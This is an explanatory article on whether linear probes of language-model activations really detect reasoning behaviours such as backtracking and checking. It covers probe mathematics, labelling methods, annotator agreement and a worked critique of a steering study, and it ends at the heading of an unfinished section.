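# Do probes of language model activations detect cognitive behaviours such as reconsidering and checking?

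## What a probe is and what it means to detect a behaviour

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, to predict some property of the input or of the network's behaviour. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. For some years, researchers mainly used probes to study linguistic properties such as part of speech. Language models now often write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Researchers have trained probes on the activations behind these traces and report that the probes detect cognitive behaviours, meaning things a model does while reasoning that people describe with words for thinking, such as reconsidering, checking or backtracking.

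Such a probe can score highly without detecting the behaviour itself, because these behaviours often occur alongside particular words or subjects. A model often writes "wait" before it backtracks, and a model that checks its working is often doing mathematics. A probe that responded only to the word or the subject would score well on many sets of examples. Probing also requires access to a model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and from models of at most 72 billion parameters.

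### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in terms of a residual stream. This is a running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts: attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (an MLP) transforms the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the vector after layer ℓ as

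h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where the last two terms are the outputs of the two parts. The vector at any layer therefore equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added.

The activation for a given token at a given layer is a vector of numbers, hundreds in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. A model with 40 layers that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning produces 80,000 such vectors. The researcher has to choose which of them to probe, and usually picks one layer and either one token or an average over several tokens.

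Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information stays there until a later layer cancels it. The activation at the word "wait" can still encode which word it was many layers later, and attention can spread that information to the tokens that follow. A probe for backtracking can therefore easily use the cue word, which often accompanies the behaviour.

### How a linear probe works

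A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b sets the threshold. The probe classifies the activation as "checking" if s is above zero and "not checking" otherwise. w is a direction in the space of activations, and s measures how far h lies along it. Researchers fit only w and b, using labelled examples, without changing the language model.

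One common way to find w is logistic regression. It converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. A simpler method, the difference of means, takes the average activation of the examples with the behaviour and subtracts the average of those without it. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) for examples with checking and (1, 1) for examples without it. Then w = (2, 0), and b = −4 puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. A new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 − 4 = 1, so the probe classes it as checking.

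Neither method uses the meaning of the label. A difference of means includes anything that differs on average between the two groups of examples, such as length or topic. Logistic regression puts weight on anything that helps separate the groups. Probes with layers of their own are more flexible, but their successes are harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that a complex probe may itself compute the property from other information in the activations, in which case its success is partly due to the probe's own computation.

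Accuracy is misleading when a behaviour is rare. If 5% of the sentences in a trace backtrack, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (*Radiology*, 1982) showed that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a disease gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen patient without it. For a probe that detects backtracking, it is the probability that a randomly chosen backtracking sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen other sentence. Say three backtracking sentences score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three other sentences score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The backtracking sentence scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC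 is 8/9, or about 0.89. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Ties count as half, so the probe that always answers "no" also gets 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are.

A direction can also serve in an experiment on the model itself. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction v to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

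The number α sets the strength, and v may be a probe's weights or a difference of means. With v = (2, 0) and α = 1, the activation (2.5, 4) from the example above becomes (4.5, 4), and the probe's score goes from 1 to 5. The score has to rise, because adding w to an activation always increases w·h. To test whether adding v changes the model's behaviour, we need to see whether the model checks its work more often in the text it writes next, and whether random directions of the same size have the same effect.

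### Four claims in one sentence

"The probe detects checking" can mean at least four things:

1. Activations predict the label "checking" better than chance.
2. Activations predict the label better than surface features of the text do.
3. The direction responds to checking, and does not respond to what merely accompanies checking.
4. The model uses the direction when it checks.

Prediction is the easiest claim to establish. The researcher keeps some labelled examples out of training and scores the probe on them. The researcher must then ask how much of that score the probe could have reached without the property of interest. Control tasks, which have deliberately meaningless labels, are designed to help answer this. Barez and colleagues list showing that information is present as one of the proper uses of probing.

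A surface feature is a property that one can read from the text without knowing what the model is doing, such as a word, a length, a position or a format. To test whether activations offer more, the researcher trains a second classifier on surface features alone, with the same labels and the same training and test split, and compares its score with the probe's. The activation at a token is a function of the text up to that token, so an ideal reader with the same text and full knowledge of the model could work out everything the activation contains. The comparison can therefore show only that a probe does better than a particular way of analysing the text. A probe that scores higher than a count of cue words may still score lower than another language model given the same sentences.

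To show that a direction responds to checking in particular, researchers need cases where checking occurs without the features that usually accompany it, or those features occur without checking. They can use test sets in which the cue word no longer goes with the behaviour, edits that insert or delete the word without changing the reasoning, or tasks and prompts unlike those in the training data. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls this discriminant evidence, a term from psychological measurement. Scores for two related properties may well correlate, but the score for one should not depend on the other when the researcher holds the first fixed. Each test is limited to the accompanying features that someone thought to vary.

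A probe's score on labelled examples cannot show whether the model uses the direction, because that is a question about cause. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe after the model, so the probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing. To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers have to alter the activations. They can add the direction and see whether the model checks more (steering), remove the direction, or replace an activation with one from a different run (activation patching). A positive steering result also needs careful interpretation, since Barez and colleagues warn that adding one vector can disturb several features at once.

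Evidence that a model uses a direction when it checks its work does not show that the direction is specific to checking. For example, a direction might track how hard a problem is, and the model might become more likely to check its work as that value rises. The model would then be using the direction when it checks, but the direction would also take high values on hard problems that the model answers without checking, and a probe built on it would raise false alarms on those problems.

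### How 95% becomes 50%

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sentences from reasoning traces, half backtrack. The word "wait" appears in 475 of the 500 sentences that backtrack and in 25 of the 500 that don't, so its presence or absence matches that of backtracking in 95% of the sentences. In a test set of the same size, the word is equally common in sentences with and without backtracking.

| | Training set: "wait" | Training set: no "wait" | Independent test set: "wait" | Independent test set: no "wait" |
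|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 475 | 25 | 250 | 250 |
| No backtracking | 25 | 475 | 250 | 250 |

A probe that responds only to "wait" is right on 475 + 475 of the 1,000 training sentences, or 95%, and its AUROC is also 0.95. It would do equally well on 1,000 new sentences from the same source, so testing it on unseen examples would not reveal that it relies on the word. On the independent test set it is right on 250 + 250 sentences, or 50%. Its accuracy on any collection is the share of cases in which cue and behaviour match. It is wrong on all 50 mismatched sentences in the original data, so a researcher who scored those separately would have seen the problem without building a new test set.

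Most probes probably respond to both the behaviour and the cue. Klein illustrates this by comparing two scores, s = B and s = B + 0.5C, where B is 1 when a sentence backtracks and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 when it contains the cue and 0 otherwise. The mixed score is 1.5 for backtracking with the cue, 1 for backtracking without it, 0.5 for the cue alone and 0 for neither. Every backtracking sentence still ranks above every other sentence, so both scores have an AUROC of exactly 1 on both the original data and the independent set. Yet inserting "wait" into a sentence raises the mixed score by 0.5, half as much as backtracking does. A fall to 50% on the independent set therefore shows that a probe depends wholly on the cue, but a perfect result there does not rule out partial dependence. Detecting partial dependence requires changing the cue alone and measuring how far the score moves.

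A probe is likely to mix a behaviour with correlated features even when the behaviour leaves a clear mark in the activations. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, considered an idealised case in which a property's own features are enough for 100% accuracy. They proved that a linear probe which maximises the margin (the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples) will still give weight to a correlated feature if that feature separates those nearest examples correctly. The extra weight doesn't improve accuracy, but it moves the nearest examples further from the boundary, which is what the training rewards. Logistic regression tends towards the same maximum-margin solution when trained long enough on data that a linear probe can separate.

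### What a behaviour word can name

Even a probe that passed all of these tests would detect only what its labels mark, and a word such as "reconsidering" covers several different things.

A label such as "reconsidering" can describe what a text is about. For example, "I had set my heart on the blue car, but on the drive home I began to doubt it" describes a person who reconsiders. Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, trained probes on short first-person stories roughly like this, with "reconsidering a belief or decision" as one of their categories. A model can process such a story without revising any conclusion of its own.

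The word can also refer to a way of writing. For example, a trace may arrive at 102, continue with "Wait, let me reconsider", then repeat the same multiplication and get 102 again. *Position* (2025) argues against treating such traces as thinking, and holds that expressions like "hmm" and "wait a minute" reveal little about whether they serve the same purposes as when people use them. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) count an "Aha!" moment only if the model abandons its initial strategy for a qualitatively different one and the change improves its performance. However, they still identify the change of strategy from the written trace.

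Finally, reconsidering can be a computation that revises an earlier conclusion, whatever words accompany it. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) defines this exactly for a model that runs the same block of layers many times before it writes anything, and whose preferred answer can be read off after every pass. The model backtracks when one answer leads for at least three consecutive passes, a different answer later leads for at least three, and the model ends on the later one. For models that reason in writing, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses forced answering, which means cutting the trace off partway, making the model answer at once, and recording the probability of each option. Doing this at successive points shows whether the preferred answer has changed. The paper calls the reasoning performative when the model is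 already confident of its final answer but keeps deliberating in writing.

A probe can learn to distinguish a model changing its answer from text that describes reconsidering or sounds like it only if its training labels make that distinction. Stories about people who change their minds contain no information about whether the model changed its own answer. Labels based on the word "wait" identify a style of writing, unless someone has also checked whether the answer changed.

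## How reconsidering, checking and backtracking are labelled

Systematic errors in a probe's labels become part of what the probe detects. Some researchers, such as Chulo and Joshi, train probes on specially written stories, but many start from reasoning traces and mark the places where the model backtracks or checks its work. They find these places by searching for cue words, by asking another language model, by reading the traces themselves, or by tracking the model's answer. These methods often pick out different sentences.

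### Keyword lists

The easiest method is to search for cue words. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model and measured backtracking as the share of words in a trace that were "wait" or "hmm". Elsewhere the paper uses "wait" and "but", or just "wait". Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, used seven words, including "however", "maybe" and "another". A "Maybe" straight after an answer therefore counts as backtracking in the second study but not in the first.

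Longer lists make it harder to assign each phrase to one behaviour. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted phrases into backtracking, self-verification and strategy switching. "Let me recheck" is on their backtracking list and "double-check" is on the self-verification list, although a model could write either before the same piece of arithmetic. "Rule out" and "dimensional analysis" are on both the self-verification and strategy-switching lists.

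Models can also repeat cue words without doing what the words describe. Ren and colleagues trained models of several sizes on long reasoning traces, and describe a 1.7-billion-parameter model that wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times without making progress, until it ran out of tokens. A keyword search would count each repetition as a check. They also tracked cue phrases during the training of a 14-billion-parameter model. After 40 training steps, its backtracking phrases on a set of coding problems had risen from none to about 18 per 1,000 tokens, while its accuracy was still about 37%. Some of those phrases may have come with real revisions that didn't help, but these can't be distinguished from empty phrases by counting alone.

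Keyword labels cause a further problem for probes. In the previous section's hypothetical training set, "wait" matched backtracking in 95% of sentences, and the other 5% could expose a probe that relied on the word. If "wait" defines the label, the match is 100%. A probe can then get a perfect score just by detecting the word, and testing it on new traces labelled the same way won't reveal this.

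### Language models as annotators

Researchers use another language model to label the sentences in a trace by their meaning. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o split each trace into parts and label each part as one of six types: initializing (restating the task and giving first thoughts), deduction, adding knowledge, example testing, uncertainty estimation or backtracking. The paper's main text defines backtracking as when the reasoning model "abandons its current approach and explores an alternative strategy". The definition in the instructions to GPT-4o is looser: the model "decides to change its approach", which it can do without trying a new one. Neither definition requires the answer to change or the old approach to have been wrong.

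None of the six labels is for checking. Example testing is the closest, but it means generating examples to test an approach. If a model redoes a sum, GPT-4o has to label that as deduction, uncertainty estimation or something else. The labels also overlap. In one of the paper's sample traces, the model starts by dividing 52 by 6, gets an awkward decimal, and writes "but maybe I should compute it step by step". It then multiplies first and divides last. The label is uncertainty estimation, although the model has changed its approach to the calculation. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes marked behaviours that weren't there and missed some that were.

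Ward and colleagues used the same set of labels. In an appendix, they compared GPT-4o's backtracking labels with a keyword search for "wait" on traces from 300 questions in logic, geometry and probability. GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking (the search's precision), and 65% of the sentences it labelled as backtracking contained "wait" (the search's recall). The F1 score, which averages precision and recall, was 64%.

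Backtracking made up fewer than 2% of sentences, so the keyword search and GPT-4o can agree on almost every sentence and still often disagree about which ones are backtracking. Suppose GPT-4o labels 200 of 10,000 sentences as backtracking. At the rates above, the keyword search would find 130 of them, miss 70 and flag about 75 others. The two methods would agree on 98.5% of all sentences, but they would disagree about more sentences (145) than they both called backtracking (130). When Ward and colleagues steered the model strongly towards backtracking, the keyword search's precision fell to 48%, so GPT-4o counted fewer than half of the sentences with "wait" as backtracking.

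They then judged the keyword matches themselves and considered about 83% of them to be real backtracking, compared with GPT-4o's 63%. Part of the gap arose because GPT-4o labelled some backtracking sentences as uncertainty estimation. The 83% covers only sentences that contain the keyword, so it doesn't show how much backtracking a human reader would find in sentences without it.

### Rules that separate checking from abandoning

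Backtracking and checking are easy to confuse because both interrupt the main line of reasoning. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, wrote rules to keep them apart. They showed a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, two consecutive steps of a trace and asked it to label the second:

- **Propose:** explore a new idea or suggest another path.
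- **Deduce:** carry out the next calculation or inference.
- **Verify:** pause to check a result or the current path "without yet abandoning it".
- **Backtrack:** explicitly recognise an error or dead end, reject the current path and go back.

Under these rules, "Wait, let me double-check that" is a check, and it becomes backtracking only if the model rejects something. The rules improve on a keyword list, but individual words still affect the labels. The instructions list "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" as signs of proposing, and "Thus" and "So" as signs of deducing. In one published example, a sentence that begins with "Perhaps" is labelled Propose, even though the model suggests a point and rejects it within that sentence. The annotator sees only one earlier step, so it can't detect whether a calculation repeats one from ten steps before.

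Li and colleagues report that the labels matched those of human experts on 92.5% of 200 randomly chosen steps. This is weak evidence that the labels for checking and backtracking are accurate. Propose and Deduce account for about 95% of the steps in one of the two sets of traces studied and 97% in the other, so 200 random steps would contain about six to nine examples of Verify and Backtrack combined. The annotator made 15 errors, so it could have mislabelled all of these examples and still scored 92.5%.

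### How well annotators agree

To allow for lopsided labels, researchers often report Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each used the labels as often as before but assigned them at random. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two people each mark four of the same 100 sentences as backtracking, but never the same ones. They agree only on the 92 sentences that neither marked, so p_o is 92%. Since p_e is 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04, or about 92.3%, κ is about −0.04 despite the high raw agreement.

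In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), two experts who reviewed labels on the traces of AI research agents agreed 92.1% of the time, but their κ was −0.014, which means they agreed about as often as expected by chance. The paper also reports 95.7% agreement between the experts and a language model, but doesn't correct this figure for chance, so it is hard to interpret when one label is much more common than the others.

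Agreement about checking and backtracking is usually better than that, though far from perfect. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), seven people labelled 84 short stretches of reasoning by the operation the model was performing, with an agreement of 0.67 on a version of κ for more than two annotators. GPT-5 chose the same label as the human majority for 76% of the stretches. If a probe were trained on GPT-5's labels, most human readers would therefore disagree with about a quarter of its training labels.

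Labellers can identify whether a trace contains backtracking more easily than where it occurs. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a κ of 0.71 between people and a language model on whether a trace contained any backtracking. Two people who counted the instances in 20 traces ranked the traces in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.91). But two people can reach the same count by choosing different sentences, and a probe that works token by token needs the location.

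Agreement also falls when a label calls for more judgement. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and model labels on 99 traces about moral dilemmas. κ was 0.65 for whether the trace contained verification and 0.58 for whether that verification was strong or weak. For QwQ-32B, one of the models, 95% of the traces with verification contained only shallow "reconsideration" and about 1% contained self-correction, so a probe trained to detect "verification" in that model would learn almost entirely from shallow examples.

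*BiasTrace* (2026) examines traces in which models might rely on stereotypes. It reports κ values of 0.64 to 0.84 for a group of labels that includes reflection on the model's own reasoning, but only 0.30 to 0.46 for a group that includes acknowledging bias. Agreement can be even lower for broad labels. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), one person and a language model labelled the same 56 steps taken by AI agents. The person marked reasoning in 8 steps and the model in 18, and κ was 0.14.

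Some ways of measuring agreement make it look higher. For *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a person corrected labels that a language model had already assigned, and the F1 score between the original and corrected labels was 0.91. According to the paper, agreement would probably be lower if the person had labelled from scratch, since someone editing existing labels may leave doubtful ones alone. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) reports a κ of 0.86 between two language models on 3,000 traces. Two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so this is evidence of consistency more than of accuracy.

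### Words without revisions, and revisions without words

Even when annotators agree perfectly, they may be identifying a way of writing rather than actual reconsidering. Cheng and colleagues measured how often a model that seems to reconsider an answer ends up changing it. They collected traces from three 32-billion-parameter models on five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. In each trace they marked the answer proposals, meaning sentences in which the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" is a proposal, but "Maybe the answer is X" is not. A language model did most of the marking, and about 90% of its selections were correct when checked against 60 traces that the researchers had marked by hand.

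Depending on the model, 84–89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed about five to nine times on average. Across all traces, one of the seven backtracking words immediately followed 52–62% of non-final proposals and fewer than 2% of final ones. The rate for non-final proposals was lower, about 40%, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The contrast between keeping the same answer and using backtracking words was sharpest for the model Olmo 3 on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. It kept to one answer in 107 of 113 traces and stated it almost ten times in each, yet a backtracking word followed 77% of its non-final proposals.

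A "wait" after an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer will change. But Cheng and colleagues' figures don't show that models write the word only out of habit. A model that writes "Wait", redoes the calculation and gets the same result has still checked its answer. A model might also give up on one method and reach the same answer by another, which is backtracking by Venhoff and colleagues' definition. The count also leaves out errors that the model corrects before it proposes any answer, and guesses that it raises and then drops. To distinguish a real check from a habit of writing, one would have to look at what the model does between one statement of the answer and the next.

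A model can also revise its reasoning without saying so. Lyu and colleagues inserted a false statement about an image, such as the wrong colour for an object, at the start of the reasoning trace and had ten models that process both images and text continue it. In more than half of the labelled traces that still reached the right answer, the model never mentioned the conflict. Some of these may not be revisions, because the researchers wrote the false statement and the model may never have relied on it.

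A smaller group of traces gives clearer evidence. In 2,914 traces, the model had committed to the false answer by the end of its reasoning, but in 742 of those (25%) it still gave the correct final answer. Lyu and colleagues found these reversals by comparing the two answers, without searching for particular words. Labels that covered only the reasoning trace would miss them, because the change comes after the trace ends.

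### A definition that needs no words

When a model reasons without writing out its steps, labels have to come from its answers. Cui and Ye, for example, define backtracking as a lasting switch from one leading answer to another. They studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can answer after any pass through its repeated layers, because its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes. Cui and Ye ran 30 passes on each of 260 multiple-choice questions, with the options in 25 different orders.

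The model backtracked in 32% of instances. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, it first favoured "fish" and later switched to "echinoderm". In 72% of the switches, it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% of the switches, it moved to the correct answer. Accuracy was 34% higher in instances with backtracking than in those without. This is probably a relative difference, of about 52% against 39%, because a gap of 34 percentage points would put accuracy without backtracking below the 25% expected from guessing.

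Cui and Ye conclude that the model is more accurate because it revises. However, they compare different questions, and the ones that lead to a switch may differ in other ways. Their definition leaves out any check that confirms the leading answer, and any switch after a lead of only one or two passes. It also requires a short list of possible answers to track. For models that reason in writing, forced answering, which means cutting the trace off early and making the model answer, can provide similar labels.

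### One trace, five sets of labels

In an invented trace, a model is asked, "A shop has 17 boxes of 6 eggs, and 5 eggs break. How many are left?" The model makes a mistake, corrects it without comment, checks the subtraction and then tries another approach. The table shows the labels that each labelling method would probably give.

| Sentence | "Wait" or "hmm" (Ward and colleagues) | Phrase lists (Ren and colleagues) | Six labels (Venhoff and colleagues) | Four labels (Li and colleagues) | Change of answer |
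|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 17 × 6 is 112, so the answer is 107. | none | none | deduction | Deduce | first answer |
| 2. 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, which makes 102, so the answer is 97. | none | none | deduction | Deduce | **changes to 97** |
| 3. Wait, let me double-check the subtraction. | **backtracking** | **backtracking** and self-verification | uncertainty estimation | Verify | no change |
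| 4. 102 − 5 is 97, so the answer is 97. | none | none | deduction | Deduce | no change |
| 5. I could count in dozens, but 17 boxes isn't a whole number of dozens, so I'll drop that idea. | none | none | **backtracking** | **Backtrack** | no change |

Both keyword methods place the backtracking in sentence 3, where the model only announces a check. The two language model annotators place it in sentence 5, where the model gives up an approach without affecting the answer. Only the method that tracks the answer picks out sentence 2, where the model corrects its mistake. An annotator who read the whole trace might notice that correction too, but Li and colleagues' rules require the model to recognise the error explicitly.

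Checking is also hard to locate. The model does the check in sentence 4, but the only label for it, Verify or self-verification, is on sentence 3, which announces the check. Li and colleagues' instructions count carrying out a calculation just announced as ordinary progress. A probe trained on such labels could learn to detect announcements of checks but not the checks themselves.

Researchers must also choose which tokens' activations to label. Venhoff and colleagues used up to ten tokens, starting with the one just before the labelled part. If sentence 3 had the label, these would include "Wait" itself. Ward and colleagues wanted to capture what leads to backtracking, so they used tokens about 8 to 13 places before it began, and found that the resulting direction worked better for steering. For sentence 3, those tokens are in sentence 2. Their activations can encode that "Wait" is likely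 to come soon, even though the model hasn't written it yet, so a probe trained on them could learn to predict the word instead of the behaviour.

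## What decoding studies report

Decoding studies report how well probes predict the labels of new examples. The meaning of a high score depends on what was labelled. Some studies label stories about people thinking, some label whole reasoning traces, and others label the answers a model reaches.

### Forty-five cognitive actions

Chulo and Joshi's paper of November 2025 covers the widest range of behaviours. They took 45 "cognitive actions" from psychological classifications, such as Bloom's taxonomy of educational objectives and Gross's model of how people regulate emotion. The list has sixteen analytical actions, fifteen emotional, seven metacognitive (about one's own thinking) and six creative, plus remembering. The metacognitive actions include reconsidering, updating beliefs and self-questioning.

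Chulo and Joshi studied Gemma-3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. The model wrote 700 first-person stories for each cognitive action, 31,500 in total. Each story was two to four sentences long and set in one of 20 everyday contexts, such as cooking or travel. The researchers fed every story back into the model, followed by the words "The cognitive action being demonstrated here is", and recorded the activation at the last token. At each layer, they trained a linear probe for each action to distinguish its stories from those for the other actions.

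The paper reports an average AUROC of 0.78 in its main text, but in an appendix the average over actions peaks at 0.948, at layer 9. Comparing a peak with an average over layers doesn't explain the difference, because the appendix's averages over all layers are also too high. It gives one for each action, including 0.988 for suspending judgment, 0.984 for counterfactual reasoning, 0.837 for "understanding" and 0.778 for "emotion responding", the lowest of the 45. Even if the other 41 actions had all scored 0.778, the overall average would be 0.789, which is still above 0.78. The two sets of figures therefore seem to come from different evaluations, and the paper doesn't explain how those evaluations differ.

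Both figures are well above 0.5, so the activations predict which action a story was meant to illustrate. It is less clear what the probes use to make this prediction.

### What the stories and the added words measure

For each story, Chulo and Joshi gave the model the action's name and a short description, and told it to focus on that action. They labelled each story with the action they had requested, but don't report checking whether the story shows that action or avoids naming it. A model that writes 700 stories about reconsidering will probably reuse phrases such as "maybe I was wrong". The 20 contexts help stop the probes from relying on topic, since every action occurs in all of them, but they don't vary the wording. Simple word counts might separate the stories almost as well as the probes do, but Chulo and Joshi report no such text baseline and no control task.

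The added words cause another problem. The natural next token after "The cognitive action being demonstrated here is" begins a name for whatever the story describes, so the activation at "is" should contain the model's prediction of that name. A probe can score highly by picking up this prediction, which amounts to prompting the model to classify the story and decoding its answer just before it is written.

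Chulo and Joshi adapted the method from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, who trained probes to detect a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in a 13-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues trained one set of probes on activations taken after an added phrase, "I think the [attribute] of this user is", and another on activations taken at the end of the user's last message. The probes trained with the phrase were slightly more accurate, at 94–98% against 91–96%. But when Chen and colleagues steered the model with the probes' weights, the probes trained without the phrase worked better, changing the reply in the intended direction on 117 of 120 questions, against 105. The difference is small, but it was in the same direction for all four attributes. Asking a model to name a property can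 therefore make the property easier to decode without giving the best direction for changing the model's behaviour.

### A claim about emotion and theory of mind

Chulo and Joshi then used their probes to study theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. They tested the model on 1,000 scenarios in which a character has a false belief. In a typical scenario, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without her seeing. The model has to choose whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, which is the right answer, or almond milk.

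Chulo and Joshi steered the model with vectors derived from the difference between right and wrong answers to such questions. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. They also counted the layers from 10 to 20 where each probe indicated that its action was present, with and without steering. According to the abstract, the count rose by 2.23 layers for "emotion perception" and 2.20 for "emotion valuing", but fell by 0.78 for "questioning" and 1.59 for "convergent thinking". They conclude that steering improves the answers by changing the model's emotional processing.

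However, each question has two options, so guessing would give 50%, and the model scored below that both before and after steering. The paper reports that 217 answers changed from wrong to right. Since the net gain was 142, another 75 must have changed from right to wrong. Steering reversed 23% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Reversing 23% of all answers at random would have raised accuracy to about 41%, because more answers were wrong than right. Random reversals could therefore account for more than half of the gain. The steering vectors also came from the same benchmark as the test questions, and the paper doesn't mention keeping the two sets apart.

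The pattern across the probes is also less clearly emotional than the conclusion suggests. The rise in emotion valuing is 0.85 layers in the main results but 2.20 in the abstract. In the version published in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), creative actions rose on average at least as much as emotional actions at all three points measured (0.35, 0.28 and 0.24 layers, compared with 0.35, 0.20 and 0.22). One figure caption includes "noticing" among the emotional actions that increased, although it is analytical in the paper's own list.

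The probes may not work on these scenarios. Chulo and Joshi trained them on short first-person stories and applied them to third-person stories with multiple-choice questions, for which they had no labels of cognitive actions. They also added the same phrase to the new texts, so the probes probably responded to how the model would describe each scenario. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) proposes instead that models perform theory-of-mind tasks using general mechanisms for detecting divergence.

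### Why steering moves a probe's score

Steering can change all of these probe scores without changing how the model reaches its answers. If a researcher adds αv to an activation h, a linear probe's score s becomes

s′ = w·(h + αv) + b = s + αw·v

The change, αw·v, doesn't depend on h, so it is the same for every activation at that layer, whatever the text is about and whether or not the model goes on to answer correctly. It is zero only if v is exactly perpendicular to w.

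The probe from the first section has w = (2, 0) and b = −4. Steering with v = (1, 3) and α = 0.5 raises every score by 0.5 × 2 = 1. An activation of (1.6, 4) scores −0.8, so the probe classes it as "not checking". Steering moves it to (2.1, 5.5), which scores 0.2, so the probe classes it as "checking". The same happens to every activation that scored between −1 and 0. Chulo and Joshi counted the layers in which a probe indicates an action, and this constant shift in scores changes such a count.

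With 45 probes, almost any steering vector will raise some scores and lower others, so one can always find a theme among the actions whose scores rose most, even for a random vector. Chulo and Joshi don't report a comparison with random vectors.

Their vectors came from layers 14 to 30 and they read the probes at layers 10 to 20. If they steered at the layers the vectors came from, nothing could change at layers 10 to 13, which the model computes first. At layer 14, the change would be exactly αw·v. At a later layer ℓ it would have two parts:

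Δs_ℓ = αw_ℓ·(v_14 + … + v_ℓ) + w_ℓ·Δ_ℓ

The first part comes from the vectors that the researchers added, which the residual stream carries forward. The second part contains Δ_ℓ, the total change in what the layers up to ℓ add to the stream in response to the steering. Only the second part could show that the model was processing the scenario differently. Chulo and Joshi report the change in layer counts, which combines the two parts.

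The researchers applied the probes after the question, after the right answer and after the wrong answer, and the emotional actions rose at all three points. The average rise was about the same after the right and wrong answers (0.20 and 0.22 layers). This fits the constant shift better than mediation, because one might expect a larger rise after the right answer if emotional processing led the model to it.

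### What a test of mediation would need

To show mediation, researchers would have to change the emotional directions separately from the rest of the steering vector. They could steer the model while holding the probe's score at its original value:

h″ = h′ − [(w·h′ − w·h) / (w·w)] w

Here h is the original activation and h′ is the steered one. The formula removes the part of the change that affects the probe and keeps the rest. In the example above, it turns (2.1, 5.5) into (1.6, 5.5), which returns the score to −0.8. If emotional processing mediates the improvement, most of the 14.2-point gain should disappear when the researchers apply the formula for the emotional probes at every steered layer. If accuracy still rose by 13 points, those directions would account for little of the gain.

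They would also need to do the reverse, adding only the emotional directions and checking whether accuracy rises. Both experiments need comparisons with random directions and with the directions for other actions, such as questioning, because any disturbance of the same size might have a similar effect. The test should use new scenarios and a model whose accuracy rises clearly above 50% with steering.

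An easier first check would be to compare the 217 answers that became right with the 75 that became wrong. If the emotional scores rose equally in both groups, the rise couldn't explain why some answers improved and others got worse.

The study shows that activations predict which action a story was written to illustrate. It doesn't show that activations predict this better than the story's words do, that the directions are specific to the named actions, or that the model uses those directions.

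### Self-correction in a model's own traces

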